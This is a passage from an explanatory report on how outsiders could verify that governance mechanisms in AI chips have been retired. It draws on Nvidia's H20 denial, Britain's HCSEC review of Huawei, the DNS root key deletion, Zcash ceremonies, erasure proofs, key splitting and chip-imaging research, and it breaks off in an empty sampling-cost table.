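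Reber also separates hardware switches from optional software such as a phone's "remote wipe". A user can turn the software off, and the maker can fix it. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), which summarises the post, points out that neither is true of a switch in the silicon. This is a reasonable argument about security. However, software controls are more acceptable to owners because they are easy to change, which also makes it hard to prove that a vendor has removed one for good.

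Nvidia's denial does not show whether the H20 has a backdoor, because a company that had agreed to hide one would also deny it. The denial is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio is probably a little above 1, because Nvidia is a listed company and a false denial could bring lawsuits and drive away customers around the world. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to keep a backdoor out of a chip made for China, but a suspicious government would reply that Washington could have compelled the company to include one.

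### What could have settled the matter

Proving that the H20 had a backdoor would have been easier than proving that it had none. An engineer could have ended the argument by switching off an H20 from another building in front of witnesses. China had plenty of H20s to experiment on, and nobody is publicly known to have done this.

The lack of a demonstrated hidden control is only weak evidence that Nvidia's chips don't have one. Engineers can monitor a chip's network traffic and would have a good chance of noticing if it regularly reported its location, but a dormant switch would send nothing until it received the right message. If that message contained a secret 128-bit code, a tester trying a billion codes a second would need about ten thousand billion billion years to try them all.

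To find a dormant switch, engineers would need the source code of the chip's firmware, proof that this code produced the firmware on the chips, and a list of every key that could sign an update. They would also need the circuit design and a way to compare it with finished chips. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver, the software on the host computer that operates the chip, but not of the firmware that runs on the chip. Nvidia may have given the regulator more in private.

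### What China did next

In the following weeks, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Sixteen months after the summons, the regulator does not appear to have published either a finding about the H20 or any of the material it demanded.

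Outsiders can learn little from these steps about whether the chip had a backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to discourage purchases of the H20 whether or not its engineers had found anything. If a chip agreement leaves the decision to a party that gains from refusing, that party could reject even perfect evidence from the vendor.

### Nvidia's own location software

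In December 2025, little more than four months after the denial, news emerged of Nvidia's optional location check. The same month, Nvidia announced a fleet-monitoring tool, also optional. Nvidia said the tool could read data from the chips but not change their settings, and that it would publish the source code of the part running on customers' machines. It repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

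The new software did not contradict Nvidia's denial, because Reber had made an exception for software that customers knowingly install, and both products fit it. But the location check works by timing a chip's signed replies, and the chip already had the key and the signing circuits for ordinary security reasons. The regulator's remark about "mature" technology was fair if it meant that Nvidia could add tracking without adding hardware. Nvidia's denial may also have been accurate about what the chips were doing at the time.

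A retirement announcement could be true in the same narrow way if a vendor deleted its location check but left the key, the signing circuits and the update system in place. Reber's distinction also depends on customers being free to refuse the software. If the Chip Security Act made it compulsory, owners could no longer turn it off, even if the code stayed the same.

### Britain reads Huawei's code

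Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade in the mid-2000s. In 2010 it agreed with the British government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, but the analysts had to pass the same security vetting as British intelligence officers, and the centre's main duty was to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The centre's director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

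After a parliamentary committee asked for stronger supervision, the government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The Board published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021.

The analysts could read the source code, but network equipment runs a binary, the ones and zeros that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Huawei compiled its products in China and shipped the binaries. It could therefore have given the analysts in Banbury clean source code to read and installed binaries built from a different version in British networks, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out.

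HCSEC's answer was to test for binary equivalence. Its analysts would compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei had released. The two could differ, as long as Huawei could easily explain any difference.

### Ten years of trying to match the binaries

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features British operators had bought, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), and the whole product could not be built from that code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished redelivering it during 2017.

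| Report | Findings on binary equivalence | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | HCSEC had tools to help with comparisons | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| May 2016 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| July 2017 | Source code incomplete, and builds not repeatable | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| July 2018 | One of four pilot products repeatable | Only limited assurance |
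| March 2019 | No operator could install that product; checks on the others unfinished | Only limited assurance |
| September 2020 | Eight builds verified | Only limited assurance |
| June 2021 | Eight builds "in line with expectations" | Specific faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

The Board was slow to change its verdict in response to these problems. Its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) called binary equivalence one of the key capabilities for long-term assurance and was satisfied with promising early work. Its 2017 report still judged the risks sufficiently mitigated, although HCSEC could not yet show that it had been reading the right code. The *Annual Report 2018* (2018) was the first to offer only "limited assurance", citing the missing link between source code and binaries as one reason.

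HCSEC's one reported success in 2018 was showing that a binary for a piece of broadband equipment matched its source code. According to the *Annual Report 2019* (2019), no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other versions that their networks did not have.

HCSEC also investigated why the other products were so difficult. Huawei's engineers had compiled the software on virtual machines they had not cleaned, which still held files from earlier builds and sometimes unrelated source code. Some of the compiling tools could produce different results from the same input. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of the build environments. It agreed with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that supervised the work, that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep trying to match one binary at a time.

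In 2019 HCSEC verified eight builds, but Huawei had prepared them specially for Britain instead of changing how it made all its software. HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations that year. It also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and could not confirm Huawei's claim that these were the versions it sold worldwide.

The *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded Huawei's promise of binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. That appears to be the last report the Board published, so outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei kept the promise. HCSEC had demonstrated binary equivalence for a few builds, with Huawei's help, eight years after it first tried.

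### Why Britain stopped buying

In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027. American sanctions had forced Huawei to replace American components, and the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could still give sufficient assurance about some products. HCSEC had already warned that it would have to put more effort into analysing hardware, which might limit how many products it could check. The government did not say that HCSEC had found a backdoor.

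HCSEC found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the problems as typical of the whole industry. But a deliberate flaw can look just like a mistake, so even reviewers with complete access to the source code cannot be sure what its programmers intended. A vendor that wanted a hidden way in could leave an ordinary-looking bug and later deny having known about it.

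HCSEC still gave Britain much more than a denial. Operators learned about the flaws, and Huawei fixed many of them under pressure. Hiding a control would also have been riskier for Huawei because about 40 vetted analysts were reading its code. China had no comparable public arrangement with Nvidia.

### Reproducible builds

Software developers now have a stronger version of HCSEC's test, called a reproducible build, in which independent parties compile the same source code and must get bit-for-bit identical binaries. Ordinary compiling often fails this test even when nobody has tampered with the code, because the tools may write the current time or the name of the programmer's folder into the file, or process files in a different order each time. To make a build reproducible, engineers record the exact version of every tool, set a fixed date and file order, and publish these instructions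 with the source code.

For a chip, the test would work as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the source code, the build instructions and the finished firmware.
2. Each outsider compiles the source code on its own computer.
3. Each compares its result with the vendor's firmware, leaving out the vendor's signature, which only the vendor can produce.

If all the files are identical, nobody has to take the vendor's word that the firmware came from that source code. Governments that distrust each other can each compile the code themselves. Tor Browser, a web browser designed for anonymity, has used this method for years, and flexHEG's designers wanted owners to be able to compile updates in the same way.

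Even if the files match, somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless. HCSEC's Oversight Board warned that a match is not evidence of quality or security. The compiler might also be compromised. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler could insert a backdoor into programs whose source code was clean. If every party used that compiler, their files would all match and contain the backdoor. Outsiders can reduce this risk by checking the compiler against a second, unrelated one. The test also covers only the file that the vendor published, so a chip might be running something else.

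### From inspected code to a retired mechanism

An outsider who wants to rely on a firmware inspection needs four things to be true:

1. The inspected source code contains no trace of the retired mechanism.
2. The vendor's firmware was built from that source code.
3. Every chip is running that firmware.
4. Nothing in the hardware below the firmware can do the same job.

If an outsider were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were unrelated, the outsider would be only about 81% sure of all four. Reproducible builds can make the second nearly certain, but that would raise overall confidence only to about 86%, because the other three need separate evidence.

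Reading the source code is easiest if the retirement update only removes the mechanism. HCSEC had to repeat much of its analysis because Huawei's patches often replaced a large part of the product. A vendor could instead publish reproducible versions of the last firmware with the mechanism and the first without it, so that reviewers could check what was removed from a short list of changes. Reviewers would still have to read the unchanged code, because a second hidden mechanism present in both versions would not appear on the list. The changes also need careful review, since in 2019 Huawei added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences while it was fixing serious flaws.

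Checking that every chip runs the inspected firmware is harder. Attestation can report the firmware's fingerprint, but the report is only as reliable as the chip's root of trust. On many boards, an owner could instead use an external reader to copy the firmware from its memory chip and compare it with the file they had compiled. If the vendor encrypts the stored firmware, it would have to give owners a way to decrypt it. A rival government cannot make this comparison in a data centre it may not enter. The vendor could simplify the check by moving every chip of a given model to one final version and publishing its fingerprint. Owners in different countries could then confirm that they had all received the same firmware, which HCSEC could never establish about Huawei's base stations.

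Firmware checks do not cover the silicon, where a circuit with its own permanent code could operate independently of the firmware. The only way to look for such a circuit is to compare finished chips with their design.

The vendor would need to prepare long before the retirement. Much of HCSEC's difficulty came from trying to add binary equivalence to a build process that Huawei had not designed for it. A chip vendor should make its builds reproducible from the first firmware that contains the mechanism, and keep the compilers and build instructions for every version. Otherwise, an outsider who wants to check a 2028 version in 2035 may find that nobody can compile it.

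Vendors also have a good reason to resist this much access. HCSEC normally reported flaws to Huawei, the British authorities and network operators at the same time. In rare cases, including one in 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that British networks could be protected first. If a Chinese government laboratory read Nvidia's firmware on the same terms, it could learn of flaws in chips around the world before Nvidia did. A retirement agreement could require inspectors to report every flaw to the vendor immediately, but the vendor could not tell whether they had withheld one.

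## Destroying a signing key before witnesses: the internet's root key

Reading a chip's firmware can show that a mechanism has been removed, but whoever holds the key that signs updates could later restore it. Destroying that key in front of witnesses seems the obvious remedy. In 2019 ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, destroyed one of the world's most important signing keys this way and broadcast the ceremonies online.

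### A copy leaves no trace

Because a key is only a number, copying it leaves no mark on the original. Witnesses who watch an engineer erase a key would see the same thing if the vendor had another copy in a safe, so the erasure alone gives them no evidence about whether a copy survives. It becomes evidence only if they also know where the key has been since it was created.

### Who held the root key

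The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Attackers can send false answers, so engineers added digital signatures. The operator of each level signs for the keys of the level below. The top level is the root zone, the list of endings such as .org and .jp. All the signatures depend on one key, the root key signing key (KSK). Validators, the computers that check signatures, store its public half. Anyone with the private half could sign a false root zone that validators would accept.

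ICANN created the first of these keys, KSK-2010, on 16 June 2010 in a vault in Culpeper, Virginia, inside a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed box that makes and uses keys without revealing them. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, published the script, the recordings from three cameras and the log of the key's generation on its page *Root KSK Ceremony 1*. In July, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 2*, staff imported the key at a second vault in El Segundo, California, so that an accident at one site could not leave the internet without it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires two encrypted backups for each site. If ICANN followed the same rule in 2010, the key had at least four backups as well as the copies in the HSMs.

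ICANN could not use the key without outsiders. ICANN's *DNSSEC for the Root Zone* describes 14 volunteers called crypto officers, seven for each vault, who held the physical keys to safe deposit boxes containing smartcards. Three of a vault's seven officers had to take part for an HSM to work. Seven more volunteers each held a share of the master key that decrypts the backups, and five shares are needed to recover it. The 21 volunteers came from several countries, and none worked for ICANN, the US Commerce Department, or VeriSign, which maintains the root zone. IANA's policy gives all the smartcards the same public PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the number of people who have to be in the room.

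AFRINIC (2010), Africa's internet address registry, circulated an account of the first ceremony. The account describes an outside audit, supported by unedited video and legal statements from key participants, and plans for four ceremonies a year.

### Deleting KSK-2010

A new key, KSK-2017, replaced the old one in October 2018. On 11 January 2019 IANA published the old key marked as revoked, so that validators would stop trusting it, and on 22 March it removed the key from the root zone.

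Some engineers asked IANA to keep the old root key's private half a little longer. A validator that had been switched off for years might trust only the old key, and a message signed with that key could lead it to trust the new one. IANA refused because nobody had clearly shown how this would work, the software would probably include the newer key anyway, and the published plan called for deletion (Prangnell, 2019, *Retention of the 2010 KSK*). A chip vendor would get similar requests from owners whose chips had missed the last update.

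Staff deleted the key at Culpeper on 16 May 2019 and at El Segundo on 14 August, so for 90 days the deletion was only half complete. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a later version of the rules, requires six steps at each site:

1. Activate the HSM.
2. Delete the key from it.
3. Check that the HSM no longer holds the key.
4. Make new backups containing only the current keys, if necessary.
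5. Destroy any backups that contain the old key.
6. Deactivate the HSM.

Deleting the key takes at least nine people, including three crypto officers and two internal witnesses. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 37*, which covers the deletion in Culpeper, says staff also planned to destroy the hardware security modules (HSMs) from 2010. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 38*, which covers the ceremony in El Segundo, provides three recordings, the script with notes made on the day, the HSM's log, and a certificate that the critical components of two HSMs were destroyed. Anyone can also download the signing computer's operating system and check its fingerprint.

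| Stage | What the public could check | What it had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, 2010 | Script, recordings and log | The HSM chose the key at random, and its maker could not predict it |
| Storage, 2010–2019 | Records of the ceremonies | Nobody copied the key at any other time |
| Revocation, January 2019 | The root zone itself | Validators received the notice |
| Deletion, May and August 2019 | Broadcasts, and for El Segundo the annotated script and logs | The HSMs really erased the key, and the staff had listed every backup |

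The deletion took place inside a sealed HSM. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) point out in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that ordinary deletion software returns only "success" or "failure", which users have to trust, especially when they cannot see the code inside the device. Crushing the HSM afterwards largely removes this worry for the copy it held.

The nine years of storage are a bigger gap. If there had been a 1% chance each year that somebody secretly copied the key, the chance of a surviving copy would have reached about 9% by August 2019. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 1%. These rates are made up, but they show that confidence in a deletion depends mostly on how well people guarded the key beforehand. ICANN's arrangements made copying difficult, because a thief would have had to defeat an HSM or win over several people from different organisations. IANA's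 policy calls only for destruction that "reasonably ensures" nobody can reconstruct the key.

ICANN also did not need the public to be certain that no copy of KSK-2010 survived. By the time of the last deletion, IANA had been telling validators to ignore the key for seven months, so a surviving copy could have fooled only machines that had missed the notice. ICANN is now retiring KSK-2017 in the same order. IANA published its successor in January 2025, and the new key took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN reported that the switch went as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

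### Zcash and the one honest party

The developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts people send, had a more dangerous secret to destroy. Before the 2016 launch they had to generate a set of public numbers, and the ordinary way of doing this also creates a matching private key, which they called "toxic waste". Anyone with that key could have made counterfeit coins, and the hidden amounts would have made the fraud hard to detect.

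Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes how six people in six places avoided ever creating the whole key. Each created one share on a newly bought computer that had never been connected to a network. They exchanged only the messages needed to compute the public numbers, kept those messages on write-once discs, and then deleted their shares. A counterfeiter would have needed all six shares, so the key could not be rebuilt if even one participant really deleted theirs.

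The organisers secretly hired a security firm, NCC Group, to be one of the participants under a false name. They also invited Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had publicly doubted the plan, and he destroyed the computer afterwards. Todd seems to have remained sceptical, since he called a later talk on the subject *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*. The company's founder conceded that nobody could prove the ceremony was honest, because all six could have colluded and filmed it "as a stage-magic trick".

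The developers later replaced these numbers in two larger ceremonies. According to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*, the first accepted 87 contributions between November 2017 and April 2018, and the second accepted over 90 by August 2018. Each ceremony needed only one honest participant. NCC Group's *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* notes that every extra participant makes it more likely that at least one is honest. If each had a 50% chance of cheating or being hacked, independently of the others, all six original participants would fail one time in 64, and all 87 would fail about one time in 150 trillion trillion.

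The chances are independent only if the participants could not all fail for the same reason. If they all run the same program, a single flaw in it could expose every share. Participants in the first large ceremony used many kinds of computers and operating systems, and one wrote a separate version of the software.

The rule suits rivals because none of them has to trust the others. If China and the United States each hold a share and China destroys its own, China knows the key can no longer be used, even if the United States kept its share. Arms inspectors normally have to watch the other side disarm, but here each side can rely on what it did itself. Third countries still have to believe that at least one holder destroyed its share. This is easier to believe of rivals, who are less likely than allies to have secretly agreed to keep their shares.

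### Proving that one device is empty

Cryptographers have also found a way to prove, without trusting a device, that it has wiped its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method that works because a full memory has no room for anything else.

Suppose a device can store exactly ten digits. A verifier sends it ten random digits, such as 4917038825, waits until the last has arrived, and then asks for all ten back. A device that has overwritten its whole memory can return them. A device that is secretly keeping a two-digit code has room for only eight, so it must guess the other two, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. A device hiding a 128-bit key would have to guess 128 random bits, with a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

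Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device answer with a short checksum. The checksum depends on a key that is the last piece of the random data, so the device cannot start computing it until it has stored everything else. With an ordinary checksum, the device could do the computation as the data arrived and throw the data away. On a small wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest checksum took another 28. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested several such protocols in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* and found them practical, though slow devices might need several seconds.

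The proof rests on three assumptions. The verifier must know how much memory the device has, since a chip with an undeclared block could hide a key there. The hardware must be unaltered, and Perito and Tsudik say that no software test can overcome tampering. The device must get no outside help during the test, because another machine could store the random data for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens the third assumption with protocols that still work when the device has a helper, as long as the connection between them is relatively slow.

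A vendor that had copied its key to another HSM a year earlier could still pass such a test without cheating, because the test shows only that the tested device is empty.

Perito and Tsudik's method is more useful on the chips themselves, which is the use they designed it for. An owner could fill a chip's firmware memory with random data, check the chip's response, and then load the final firmware. This would erase any mechanism in that memory, whatever the chip's root of trust reported. It would not remove permanent code or circuits, though. The vendor would also have to build chips that let owners overwrite all of the firmware memory, because a chip that accepts only signed firmware would normally reject random data.

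### Splitting a chip's update key

A vendor that created and held its update key alone cannot prove that the key is gone, even if it destroys the key on camera, because it may have kept a copy. Splitting an existing key among several governments has the same problem. The governments would have to create the key together before the vendor ships the first chip.

In a toy version, three states each secretly choose a number from 0 to 99, and the key is the last two digits of the sum. If they choose 17, 88 and 37, the sum is 142 and the key is 42. Any two states together know nothing about the key, because the third number could make it anything from 0 to 99. Real schemes use much larger numbers and let the holders sign together without adding up their shares. Chips could instead require a separate signature from each state, as flexHEG's would, and the effect on retirement would be the same.

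Zcash's participants could delete their shares once they had finished, but the holders of an update key would need theirs for every security fix over several years. This gives thieves more time and rules out having 87 holders. It also lets one careless or hostile holder end all updates by losing a share. The usual solution is to require only some of the shares for signing, but then more holders must honestly delete theirs when the key is retired.

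| Shares needed to sign an update | Shares the scheme can afford to lose | Holders who must destroy their shares to end it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 5 |

If an update needs *k* of *n* shares, retiring the key requires destroying *n* − *k* + 1 of them. A four-of-five threshold may be a sensible compromise between two blocs. Updates would still be possible if one share were lost, and if each bloc held two shares and a neutral state held the fifth, either bloc could retire the key by itself.

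Countries that hold no share of the key are less safe. If the key is split between Washington and Beijing, an Indian company whose chips depend on it is protected only while the two disagree. In a crisis, they could agree to restore limits on everyone else. Countries that import chips would do better to insist on a share of their own.

Firmware signed with the vendor's ordinary key could also reinstall the mechanism. To prevent this, either the governments would have to co-sign routine security fixes too, which would delay urgent ones, or the chip's permanent code would have to stop updates signed with the vendor's key from changing any part of the firmware that could restrict the owner.

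### Making the chips ignore the key

Engineers can also make the key useless, as IANA did before it deleted anything. Blowing a fuse could make the chip's permanent start-up code reject everything signed with the old key, however many copies of the key exist. The parts needed are ordinary. For example, Perito and Tsudik mention a microcontroller with fuse bits that nobody can restore without opening the package.

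Having chips ignore the key also deals with two dangers that remain after its destruction. Firmware signed before the retirement still has a valid signature, so someone could reinstall an old version containing the mechanism unless the chip rejects it. The key's public half also remains in every chip, and if it is an RSA key, the type used for the DNS root, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private half from it.

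Destroying a split key has the different advantage of covering even chips that outsiders cannot find or inspect. A rival government that destroyed its own necessary share knows that nobody can sign a new update for any of those chips.

Destroying the key stops anyone from signing anything new, but it leaves the mechanism on the chips. The governments must therefore first sign a final update that ends the rules and has no expiry date. They should then wait, perhaps for a year, while owners install it and report faults, because nobody could correct a mistake once the key was destroyed. The update would still work after that, so if the governments published it widely, the owner of a chip found in a warehouse ten years later could still install it, provided the chip did not demand a fresh signature.

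## Opening chips to look: imaging experiments and sampling

Fuses and final updates act on circuits that outsiders have never seen. An outsider who doubts the vendor's description of those circuits can buy a chip, take it apart and image it with an electron microscope. Researchers have measured how well this works, though on smaller and older chips than those that would carry a governance mechanism.

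### Comparing a chip with its design file

Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each carry out a simple operation. The design file records where each cell goes, including the filler cells that occupy gaps and carry out no operation. A dishonest factory could put a working cell where the file has a filler, or swap one working cell for another. To find such changes, an inspector has to compare the finished chip with the file cell by cell.

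In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* whether comparing chips with their design files could reveal manipulations. The team had both because Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and had a factory make them. Nobody could rebuild the finished chips, so Moos edited the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing where to look.

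Moos made ten changes to the design file for each chip. In four places the edited file showed a filler where the chip had a working cell, as if somebody had added the working cell at the factory. In the other six it showed the wrong kind of working cell. The searchers stripped the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand images of the lowest layer. Their software then compared each cell with a reference cell of the same type.

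The four chips came from different manufacturing generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm). A lower number means smaller and more tightly packed transistors.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Exchanged cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
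| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a speck or hair could hide a whole row.

Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that people could quickly sort out the false alarms by hand. He also said that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars, and that the method is so complex and expensive that it is worth using only when there is already a concrete suspicion. The method also destroys the chip, so an inspected chip can't go back into use.

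### Cells that look the same

Three years later, another team that included Moos and Becker reanalyzed the same images. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. Their software found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three the first team had missed. It cut false alarms for exchanged cells from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but produced more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like connections.

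They also found pairs of cells that do opposite things but have identical patterns of connections. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each. Software that compares those patterns cannot tell such cells apart, even in a perfect image. Dorschel and colleagues worked out, without manufacturing anything, that changing just two cells could defeat a processor's access checks and go unnoticed in images of this kind.

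Results were worse for the smaller generation because its cells generally looked more alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue and think that better microscopes alone will not solve the problem. A designer can leave the nine confusable cell types out of the 28 nm design, which adds 0.013% to its area and 0.022% to its power use. Any cell swapped in would then look different from the one it replaced. The designer has to do this before the factory makes the chip, so this is another step a vendor would need to take years before a retirement.

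Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that most forms of inspection would miss changes to the chemical make-up of individual transistors. Dorschel and colleagues note that special microscope methods can reveal some of these changes, but that using them across a whole chip would be costly.

### How far this reaches towards current AI chips

The leading AI chips are made on 3 to 5 nm processes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on chip reverse engineering, found only four publications on chips of 22 nm or below. None covered the newest type of transistor, which factories have been making since about 2022. The survey concludes that outsiders cannot properly verify current-generation chips.

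The most recent work extends these limits only a little. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition model to trace the metal wiring in pictures of 14 chips, from 200 nm down to 20 nm. Its error rate, which counts false breaks and false joins in the wiring, was 0.62% when the training included images from all 14 chips, and 5.53% when the model was trained on seven chips and tested on the other seven. The second rate is far below the 22.25% of the best earlier method, but an inspector tracing millions of wires would still have many mistakes to correct.

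Electron microscopes can image the smallest modern transistors, but covering a whole chip takes far too long. Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a trade magazine, estimated in 2021 that imaging one layer of one square millimetre of a 14 nm chip would take about 29 days and produce 1.25 terabytes of data. At that rate, a single microscope would need more than 60 years to image one layer of a large AI chip, which covers about 800 square millimetres, and a hundred microscopes would need about eight months. A modern chip has more than a dozen layers, and a 3 nm chip needs finer images than a 14 nm one.

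The number of false alarms would grow too. At the rate seen in the original 28 nm test, an 800-square-millimetre chip would produce about 300,000 for people to check. Even in chip factories, traditional electron-beam tools can inspect only a small fraction of each chip at 7 and 5 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes*.

Commercial and government laboratories probably do better than the published research, but they would still have to choose which parts of the chip to examine. The area around a retirement fuse might be small enough to photograph in days. A hidden second mechanism could be anywhere, so finding it would mean searching the whole chip.

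### Infrared and X-rays

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, developed a method called IRIS so that ordinary users could inspect a chip already fixed to a circuit board. It works because silicon is almost transparent to infrared light with a wavelength slightly above 1,000 nm. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone infrared lamps at the back of the chip, and photographed the light reflected by the lowest metal layer. An exposure takes several seconds and does not damage the chip.

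Each pixel in Huang's pictures covers one to two microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A logic cell on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall, so the camera cannot show single cells. It can show large blocks, such as memory and the circuits that connect the chip to the board, and Huang thinks it could measure the size of a memory block to within a few rows even on a chip below 10 nm. It could therefore reveal an added processor with its own memory, but not a swap of two cells.

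Huang suggests combining the imaging with a self-test built into the chip. Someone trying to fool a well-designed test would need extra circuits to produce the right answers, and those circuits could be large enough to show up in the images. This works best when the chip's design is public, because otherwise an inspector doesn't know what each region is supposed to be. The back of the chip also has to be bare once the cooler is off. A flexHEG enclosure would cover it, and some manufacturers have begun putting power wiring there, which would block the view.

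X-rays can see finer detail, but only in tiny pieces of a chip or at a few very large facilities.

| Method | Finest detail | What the inspector gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | About 1 micron | Nothing, if the back of the chip is bare |
| Commercial X-ray scanners | 300 nm to 1 micron | Usually nothing |
| Experimental laboratory X-ray | 75–80 nm | The chip, which has to be ground thin |
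| X-rays from a synchrotron | 4 nm | The chip, for the finest images |
| Electron microscope | A few nm or less | The chip |

In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report imaging about 1,200 cubic microns of a 130 nm chip at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scan took just over ten hours, compared with 240 hours using their previous detector. At the new speed, imaging a full square millimetre would still take years.

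A synchrotron is a particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how Swiss researchers used one to image a sample cut from a modern chip at 4 nm resolution. The sample was less than five microns across, and covering an 800-square-millimetre chip would take about 40 million of them. In separate work, the institute imaged part of a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution without cutting out a sample. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection and say they are working on faster ones.

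### Whether a picture can show a set fuse

A strong current sets some fuses by breaking a thin conducting link, and an electron microscope can usually show the break. Antifuses, which flexHEG's designers would scatter across the chip, are harder to read because setting one changes only a tiny spot in a very thin insulating layer. Images like those in the Bochum experiment would probably miss that change, although specialist methods might not.

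Both kinds are normally too small for an infrared camera to see. A designer who planned for the mechanism's retirement could make the fuse several microns wide and place it where the camera has a clear view, so that an owner could check every chip without damaging any. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built such a fuse for an AI chip.

Along with an image of a fuse, inspectors also need the chip's design to know which of many fuses to look at and what it disables. They could work more efficiently by dissecting a few chips to confirm that a pair of outside contacts leads to the retirement fuse, then checking the rest with an electrical meter.

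A factory prints all chips of one version from the same set of patterns, called masks, so a hidden circuit in one would normally be in all of them. Inspectors can therefore learn about that version's circuits by dissecting only a few chips. Infrared pictures of many others could help show that they are the same version, unless the differences were too small for the camera to detect. Fuses and firmware can differ from one chip to the next, so inspectors need a much larger sample to check them.

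### How many chips to test

Suppose a share *p* of the chips still hold a live mechanism, and an inspector tests *n* chips chosen at random. The chance that all of them are properly retired is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the inspector catches at least one live chip with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, testing 299 chips gives a 95% chance of catching one.

For 95%, the required sample is roughly three divided by the share. It hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 299 chips are enough for a fleet of 50,000 or five million. The costs below assume that the test destroys the chips and that each is worth $30,000 to $40,000, the range Nvidia's chief executive gave for its Blackwell chips in 2024. If current prices differ, the totals would change in proportion.

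| Share of chips still live | Chips to test for a 95% chance of catching one | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
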